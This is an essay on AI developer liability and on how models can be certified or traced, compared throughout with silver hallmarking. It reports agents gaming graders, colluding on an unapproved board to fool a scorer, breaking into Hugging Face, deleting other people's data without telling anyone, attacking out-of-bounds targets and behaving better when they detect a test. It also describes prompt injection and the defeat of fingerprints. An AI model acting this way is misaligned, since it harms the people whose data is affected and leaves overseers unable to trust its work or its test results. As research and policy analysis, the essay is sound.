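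For smaller claims, the cost of evidence is often the main obstacle. If an agent destroys stock records worth $50,000 to a shopkeeper, and an expert study of the developer's testing costs $200,000, the shopkeeper won't sue for negligence even if she has a strong case. Strict liability would make the study unnecessary. She would still have to prove that the agent caused the loss, which could be difficult if even the developer did not know what its agents were doing.

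The developer also has the most control over an agent in its own tests, because it decides what the agent can reach, how closely to watch it and whether to run the test. Hugging Face could improve its security, but it could not stop OpenAI's test.

Weil's main argument in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) is that a developer will take too many risks unless it has to pay for the harm, because it earns money from a risky model while other people bear much of the risk. Weil thinks negligence liability only partly corrects this incentive, because reasonable care requires only well-established safety practices.

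Suppose a developer has followed every established practice and still faces a 1% chance of a $500 million accident, an expected loss of $5 million. Research costing $2 million would produce a new safeguard that halved the chance. Under negligence, the developer would probably owe nothing with or without the safeguard, so the research would only cost it money. Under strict liability, the research would reduce its expected damages by $2.5 million, which is more than the research would cost.

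### Innovation, misuse and regulation

The most common objection is that liability would hold back useful technology. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) predicted that two earlier bills from Hawley, including the AI LEAD Act, would set back American AI and the economy. The objection is most convincing when a model brings large benefits that its developer cannot charge for. Suppose a model brings society $100 million in benefits, of which the developer keeps $20 million, and causes $30 million in expected harm. Releasing it would leave society $70 million better off, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $10 million and would cancel the model.

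Weil replies that developers can often make a model safer without losing much of its benefit. If a $5 million safeguard cut the expected harm to $10 million, the developer could pay for both and still make $5 million. Where no such safeguard exists, he would subsidise useful models rather than let their developers leave other people with the losses. This is fairer to the victims, but the government would have to be able to tell which models deserve the money.

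Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI law at the University of Texas, worries about smaller developers and thinks AI norms are too new for courts to rely on existing liability law. Weil (2025) responds to him in *The Case for AI Liability*. Unsettled norms seem a better argument against negligence than against strict liability, because strict liability does not require a court to decide what a reasonable developer would have done. A threshold like the institute's would exclude small developers, though they could still face other claims.

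Misuse is a more serious objection. Suppose a fraudster steals $200,000 with a model's help but could have stolen $150,000 with ordinary emails. The model added $50,000 to the loss, but under a strict rule its developer could have to pay the full $200,000. The fraudster might also have been able to use any of several other models. A developer that had to pay for every such crime might refuse many honest requests that looked suspicious.

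However, victims can rarely collect damages from criminals, and the Institute for Law & AI told US senators that existing law would deter criminal misuse too little. Even Dean Ball, who proposed the safe harbour for misuse, concedes in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that supporters of liability have a point, and asks whether users with little technical knowledge should bear all the risks.

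A reasonable compromise would make developers strictly liable for what their own agents do, but liable for what criminals do with their models only if the developers were negligent. A quarry is liable if its blasting throws a rock through a window, however careful it was. If a thief steals its dynamite and blows open a safe, the quarry's liability would usually depend on whether it had locked the dynamite up.

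Opponents also argue that liability duplicates regulation. Arba Kokalari made this argument in October 2026, when the European Parliament argued over the AI liability directive, which the European Commission had withdrawn in a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The dispute split the parties that normally support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Stanciuc reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake".

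The withdrawn directive would still have required victims to prove fault, but it would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the fault had caused the system's harmful output. Kim van Sparrentak, the Dutch Green, wanted a new law that also covered testing and development. Her proposal would be more relevant to the Hugging Face break-in, because the EU's new product liability rules apply only to products that have reached the market or gone into use.

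The claim that liability duplicates regulation is a weak argument against compensating victims. Britain requires drivers to pass a test, and an injured cyclist can still sue a driver who has passed. The United States also has less federal regulation to duplicate. In September 2026, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call.

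The overlap matters more if one asks whether liability or regulation should be the main safeguard. Weil was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who wanted liability to fill gaps until regulation was ready. He argues that regulators know less about frontier models than developers do and must set their rules before an accident has revealed anything. A developer that expected to pay for accidents would adopt the most worthwhile precautions without a rule requiring them.

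But in *The Limits of Liability* (2024), Weil accepts that liability can't do everything. He points out that many governments are immune from lawsuits and that officials respond more to politics than to costs. If a government took over the leading developers, the threat of damages would have little effect on how they behaved.

### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

Any liability rule also depends on the developer's ability to pay. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil describes some harms as "practically non-compensable", including human extinction, after which nobody could sue, and disasters that would stop the courts from working. A smaller disaster could also cost far more than a developer or its insurers could pay. At $10 million a death, a million deaths would come to $10 trillion.

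Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. A developer with $10 billion of assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year.

| Developer's assets | Its expected loss per year | Share of the expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | 0.1% |
| $10 billion | $10 million | 1% |
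| $100 billion | $100 million | 10% |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | 100% |

Now suppose a safeguard costing $20 million a year would halve the chance of disaster. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. The developer with $100 billion would buy it because it would save $50 million in expected liability, but the developer with $10 billion would save only $5 million and would not buy it if it considered only money.

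The developer would have even less reason to adopt a safeguard that made the disaster smaller, as a limit on how many copies of an agent can run at once might. Halving the harm to $500 billion would also prevent $500 million of expected harm, but it would save the $10 billion developer nothing, because a disaster of either size would bankrupt it.

In such cases negligence can deter better than strict liability. Suppose the safeguard that halves the chance of disaster costs $8 million. Under strict liability, it reduces the $10 billion developer's expected liability by only $5 million, so the developer refuses to buy it. Under negligence, a developer that buys it has taken reasonable care and owes nothing even if the disaster happens. The $8 million safeguard then removes the whole $10 million in expected liability, so the developer has a reason to buy it. This works only if courts know which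 safeguards a reasonable developer would use, and Weil doubts that they do for frontier AI.

These figures account only for financial motives. A developer's staff would also not want to cause a catastrophe, and might be among its victims. But a large company might put a risky model in a subsidiary with few assets, which would make the problem worse.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil suggests requiring developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. A developer could not deploy a model without either buying a policy or persuading investors to put up the money.

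Suppose the law requires the $10 billion developer to insure itself for another $50 billion. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the insurer has to charge at least $50 million a year. If the $20 million safeguard halves the chance, the premium can fall by $25 million. The developer's expected loss on its own assets also falls by $5 million, so it saves $30 million in total and buys the safeguard.

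The insurer would first have to be convinced that the safeguard worked. Unlike the private auditors in most of the American bills, it would lose money if it was wrong. Developers would also bear the cost of a dangerous model from the day they deployed it, rather than after an accident that their managers might not expect.

Yet the policy and the developer's assets would together cover only 6% of a $1 trillion disaster. The policy might also be impossible to buy. Allen (2026) warns in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers are withdrawing from AI risks. If nobody sold the required cover, the law would in effect ban every developer that could not find the money elsewhere. Weil accepts this consequence. To avoid a ban, a government would have to require less insurance or share the risk itself.

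The United States spreads liability for nuclear accidents across the industry. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators must carry insurance, and the law limits what they owe after an accident. If the damage exceeds one operator's policy, owners of other reactors also contribute. Weil thinks this is a poor model for AI, because regulators know how to make a reactor safe but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable model safe. A cap on liability would remove much of a developer's incentive to learn how to make models safe.

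An insurance requirement that began only when a developer deployed a model would not have applied to the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. To cover tests like that one, the requirement would have to begin when a developer first trained or tested a model with dangerous capabilities.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil also proposes making developers pay for disasters that nearly happened. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its human supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm.

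Ordinary damages would come to $10 million. But a system that deceives people in this way might have done something far worse. If a jury found that deploying it had created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected harm would be $2 billion, and Weil would give each participant an extra $20 million. The developer would pay for the risk while it could still afford to. Medieval legislators had a related idea when they set the penalty for bad silver at double its value, which was more than the buyer had lost.

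American law would have to change before courts could award the punitive damages Weil proposes. Courts normally award such damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil expects that claimants could seldom prove either. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages, and Weil's would be 200 times the ordinary damages. He thinks state courts or legislatures could drop the recklessness requirement, but a state could not simply repeal the limit on the ratio, because it rests on the US Constitution.

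The extra damages would also depend heavily on the jury's estimate of the risk. They would be $200 million if the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02%, and $20 billion if it put the chance at 2%. Expert witnesses might disagree by at least that much. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate such risks, at least implicitly, and that a jury would know more because it could study an actual failure. That is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, but it still leaves developers uncertain about how much they might owe.

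Even if the jury estimated the risk correctly, the damages might be too low. If only one in ten equally dangerous deployments led to a near miss that people could sue over, a developer considering such a deployment would expect to pay a tenth of $2 billion, or $200 million. To make the developer account for the whole risk, the jury would have to award $20 billion, which could bankrupt the developer and bring back the original problem.

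Weil acknowledges that his approach works badly when such warnings are unlikely. Courts would have many chances to charge a developer for the larger risk if its agent made many small, visible mistakes, but they would have no chance to do so if the agent behaved well until it caused a catastrophe.

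## What could a developer's mark certify, and could it be traced?

A developer's mark could certify which company released a model. It could also record the model's result on a particular test, but nobody can yet measure a model's safety as a single number that a second tester would confirm, the way an assay office can measure silver's purity. A model is easy to trace while its files are unchanged. Once someone alters it, tracing depends on statistical tests, which a determined person can often defeat.

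### What an assayer can measure

Suppose the Birmingham office finds that a spoon is 925 silver. The Edinburgh office can test the same spoon ten years later and get the same result, because the metal hasn't changed and both offices measure the same thing. The result also holds outside the laboratory, because using the spoon doesn't change its silver content.

A hallmark certifies the fineness of the metal, but a language model has no comparable single property. A model that writes good code for one company may delete another company's database, because its instructions, tools and task are different there. A developer's mark could still certify something narrower, such as the model's score on a named test or that the developer followed a certain process before release.

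### Gray Swan's cheating test

The nearest thing to a public assay of AI models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security firm Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. One of its 17 tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task without properly doing it, for example by tampering with the program that grades its work.

Gray Swan tests each model in 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which the model cheated. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

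| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the figures at both ends of the range. A gap that wide is useful to a buyer even if the exact numbers are a little off, but small gaps are harder to interpret. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so a company that gave it 1,000 tasks like those in the test might expect it to cheat on 12 to 78 of them.

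Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train their models on them. This is sensible, but it means a developer who disputes a score can't ask another laboratory to repeat the test. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private tests to developers.

### Why a good score may not carry over

The larger difficulty is that a model's cheating rate depends heavily on its circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too.

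Labelling a cheat as rejected did not help much, since most agents still copied it. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no teammates' answers to copy, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest.

A deployer that ran hundreds of agents together could not rely on a score from agents working alone. Faisal reports that about 1,200 of the agents that broke into Hugging Face exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the scorer.

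The type of task matters as well. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of the model at the top of Gray Swan's ranking, in simulated cybersecurity exercises. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such attacks, and OpenAI may have improved the model since, so this result doesn't conflict with Gray Swan's. But a buyer who saw only one of the two results would get a very different impression depending on which it was.

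Models can also do well on one kind of safety and badly on another. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models, but were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. If a mark carried a single safety score, whoever set the score would have to decide how to weigh cheating against vulnerability to injection.

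Testers also miss some of the cheating. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes a test in which AI models had to find the cheating commands in 169 records of agents doing research. A record contained 264 commands on average, and typically only one was a cheat. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false alarms. A checker that found 65 of 100 cheating commands and wrongly flagged 35 innocent ones would score about the same.

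*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting known loopholes in tasks, so that a program can detect with certainty whether an agent has used one. An agent that uses a loophole nobody planted could still go unnoticed. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds, and NIST, the American standards agency, warns that its figures show what its current tool detects and are not absolute claims about any model.

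A developer could still honestly warrant a result like Gray Swan's if the mark named the test, the date and the exact version of the model. Like an MOT certificate, the mark would cover only the condition of what was tested on the day of the test. A deployer that gave the model new tools or trained it further would need a new test.

### Outside judges of a developer's process

A developer could instead promise that it had followed a process, such as testing every model for dangerous abilities before release. An outsider can check fairly easily whether the developer ran the tests. Judging whether the tests were good enough is much harder, as the evaluation group METR found when it reviewed Anthropic's work in the autumn of 2026.

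Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk that its models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended. The case that this risk was low rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe problems across the whole model are very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. One is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and behave better during them than usual, a problem that assayers don't face when they test metal.

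In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities rather than because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. An assayer in the same position would have to tell a customer that the silver was probably sterling, but that the test might have missed a substandard alloy.

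The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that Anthropic later gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, and that Anthropic had no veto over their published risk analysis.

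Even so, the public could not check much of what METR saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and give its overall conclusions. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure which was right.

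They also disagreed about a threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers accept that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but think those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic sets its own thresholds and had updated this one since its previous risk report. A goldsmith cannot change the sterling standard of 925 parts silver per thousand, and two assayers would soon agree on whether a measured purity meets it.

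Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Outside review is still useful because it can push a developer to make a better case. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. But a mark based on such a review could certify only that METR had examined certain evidence about certain models and reached an opinion, so it could not guarantee that the models were safe.

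A developer can warrant its own identity much more firmly than its model's behavior. The statement "Anthropic released this model" stays true however the model behaves, and it is roughly what a sponsor registers with an assay office. It helps a victim only if someone can match it to the model that did the harm.

### How to sign a model

The usual candidate for a developer's mark on an open-weight model is a cryptographic signature. A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up about 140 gigabytes, often split across many files. The developer first runs each file through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single weight changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that matches a given hash.

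The developer then lists the hashes of all the files and hashes the list. It signs the result with a pair of keys, one secret and one public. Real keys are enormous numbers, but the arithmetic also works with small ones. Suppose the developer publishes 33 and 3, keeps 7 secret, and gets a hash of 5.

1. To sign, the developer multiplies seven 5s together, which gives 78,125, and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature.
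2. The developer publishes the signature alongside the model.
3. To check it, a deployer multiplies three 14s together, which gives 2,744, and divides by 33. The remainder is 5.
4. The deployer hashes the downloaded files. If the result is also 5, the files match what the developer signed.

If someone had altered the weights, the files might hash to 6, but the signature would still give 5, so the check would fail. The forger would need the secret number to make a valid signature for the altered files. With numbers this small anyone could work it out, but with keys of several hundred digits nobody can do so in a useful time.

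The deployer must also know that the public key belongs to the developer. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first full version of its model-signing software in April 2025. A developer can use it to sign a model with its own key or through Sigstore, a service that ties the signature to an account and records it in a public log. Anyone who steals a developer's private key can sign as that developer, much as a thief could strike a silversmith's mark with a stolen punch.

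A signature is much more fragile than a hallmark, which survives years of polishing. Fine-tuning the model invalidates the signature, and so does rounding the weights to make the model smaller, even if the model's answers barely change. A failed check shows that the files differ, but not by how much or who changed them.

An honest deployer could sign its altered version with its own key and include the hash of the original. Anyone could then trace the altered version to the original, much as the numbered certificate on an altered piece of silver leads to the office that checked it. But the signature is a separate file, which a dishonest deployer can delete. Signatures are therefore good at protecting developers from blame for models they never released and deployers from tampered copies, but they do little for people harmed by someone who wanted to hide a model's origin.

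### Recognising an altered model

Researchers have tried to solve this with fingerprints, which identify a model by features that survive alteration. In one approach, the developer trains the model to answer secret questions in an unusual way. For example, the developer might record in advance that its model answers a particular meaningless string of words with "heron". If a suspect model gives the same answer, it is probably a copy.

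Each check reveals one of the secret questions, and a deployer who sees it can block it, so the developer needs a large supply of them. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Anshul Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 fingerprints in an eight-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama without making it noticeably worse. They also showed that fingerprints could survive ordinary fine-tuning.

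Someone who has stolen or misused a model may deliberately attack its fingerprints, which is a harder test than ordinary fine-tuning. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), a team that again included Nasery completely defeated ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. Whoever runs the model has a big advantage because they can inspect every question and change any answer before sending it.

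A second approach compares models' weights and needs no planted mark. Training starts from random weights, so two models that started separately should resemble each other only by chance, while a fine-tuned copy usually stays close to its parent. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Sally Zhu and colleagues compared the weights of 21 open models, 210 pairs in all, and correctly identified every related pair.

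A cheat can disguise a copied model by rearranging its internal parts, which changes the order of the weights but not the model's answers. Zhu's team developed another test that matches the parts of two models by how they respond to the same input. It still worked after such rearrangements, and even after individual layers were retrained. But it requires the suspect model's weights, which a deployer is unlikely to hand over without a court order.

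Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena avoided that requirement in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025). They gave the same prompts to a suspect model and its possible parent, then checked whether their answers agreed more often than those of unrelated models. Across more than 600 models, the test found 80% to 90% of the true descendants. When it identified a model as a descendant, it was right 90% to 95% of the time. The largest models tested had four billion weights, far fewer than frontier models have.

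Those are good results for a researcher, but a court would need to treat them carefully. Suppose someone tests 1,000 suspect models, of which 100 derive from a particular original. The test might correctly flag 85 of them and wrongly flag 7 others, so about 92% of the flagged models would be descendants. If only 10 of the 1,000 were descendants, it would correctly flag 8 or 9 and still wrongly flag about 8. Only slightly more than half of the flagged models would then be descendants, even though the test's error rates were the same.

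In July 2025, Huawei and a group calling itself HonestAGI disputed whether Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE was built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. HonestAGI compared patterns in the two models' weights, reported a correlation of 0.927, and concluded that Huawei had built on Alibaba's model. Huawei denied it. People who disagree about a spoon can take it to an assay office, but no equivalent body had the authority to settle this dispute.

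### What the customer can see

A customer who uses a model over the internet can check even less, because the weights stay on someone else's computers and the customer has no file to hash. The deployer could display a valid signature, but that would prove only that a signed model exists, not that it produced the customer's answer. Asking the model its name is also unreliable, since the deployer can instruct it to give any name.

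If the original weights are public, an expert can compare a service's answers with those of the original model. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin did this for four Llama models in *Model Equality Testing* (2025). Of 31 commercial services, 11 gave answers whose pattern differed from that of the weights Meta had released. Compressing a model to save money can also change its answers, so a difference does not prove cheating. Nobody outside the developer can run this comparison for a closed model.

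Some newer chips can sign a statement of what software they have loaded, which would let a customer confirm the model's hash remotely. The customer would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the deployer would have to agree to use the feature.

For now, a victim's best evidence is probably the deployer's records. Bills from the developer and logs of which model answered each request could identify a supplier much more reliably than a fingerprint. In the silver trade, the ledgers of Parker and Wakelin similarly identified workmen whose marks were not on the silver.

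### Licences that require a name

Some developers already require deployers to identify the model they use. Under Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, anyone who distributes the model, or offers a product that contains it, must prominently display "Built with Llama". If they use it to make and release another model, that model's name must begin with "Llama".

This is close to a maker's mark that survives alteration, but the deployer can choose where to put the notice. The heating company with the faulty boiler controller could put it in the product documentation, which a tenant might never see. The notice also identifies only the original developer. If another firm had removed the model's safeguards before the heating company downloaded it, that firm's name might not appear.

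Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, applies a similar rule only to successful products. Its licence for Kimi K2 requires deployers to show the model's name prominently on the user interface of any commercial product that has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. Small companies, which are the least likely to be able to compensate a victim, can use the model without naming it.

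In March 2026 Cursor, whose agent deleted PocketOS's database a month later, launched a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built it on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. TechCrunch's *Cursor admits its new coding model was built on top of Moonshot AI's Kimi* (2026) reports that a user noticed "Kimi" in the model's internal identifier. Cursor then confirmed the connection, and Moonshot said Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial arrangement. The user traced the model within days, but only because Cursor had not changed the identifier.

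These clauses are private terms, so Meta or Moonshot can choose whether to enforce them, and an injured customer normally has no right to. They also have little effect on a criminal who alters a model and releases it anonymously.

### New York's register

New York's RAISE Act instead requires the developer to identify itself to the state. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened for large frontier developers ahead of the law's start on 1 January 2027. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million will also have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

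New York's scheme resembles a sponsor's registration without the punch used to mark each item. Officials will know which companies develop frontier models and how to reach them, but the law does not require a company's name on each copy of a model. Like the AI LEAD Act's register of agents, New York's register is most useful after someone has worked out which developer to pursue. A small firm that fine-tunes a large firm's model into a dangerous version may not have to register.

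### The EU's mark for AI-generated content

The EU's scheme comes closest to a literal mark, though it marks a model's output rather than the model itself. The law firm DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) compares the scheme to hallmarking, with the provider of an AI system as the assay office, the deployer as the silversmith who sells to the public, and the viewer as a shopper turning over a spoon.

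Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to make AI-generated content detectable by machines. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, with a delay until 2 December for systems already on the market. The voluntary code, published in June, explains how to comply. Under the code, most content should carry at least two layers of marking, a signed record attached to the file and a watermark. The watermark is an imperceptible pattern in the content itself that may survive if someone removes the record. Plain text needs only one layer because it can't carry an attached record.

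Deployers must also tell people when they publish deepfakes or some AI-written text on matters of public interest. The code offers them a standard icon for this. Breaking the underlying rules can lead to the same fines as breaching a provider's duties for high-risk systems.

The comparison with an assay office is too generous to providers, because an assay office is independent of the silversmith, whereas an AI provider marks its own system's output, like the country goldsmith of 1423. The provider's mark also certifies less than the goldsmith's did. DLA Piper points out that disclosure shows where content came from and is not a warranty of its quality, so the mark doesn't show whether a video is accurate.

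The mark need not identify the developer either. The code lets providers add the system's name and other details about the content's origin, but doesn't require them to. A person defamed by a fake video might therefore learn that AI had made it, but not which developer's AI. Many of the harms that agents cause, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database, also involve no content that anyone would label.
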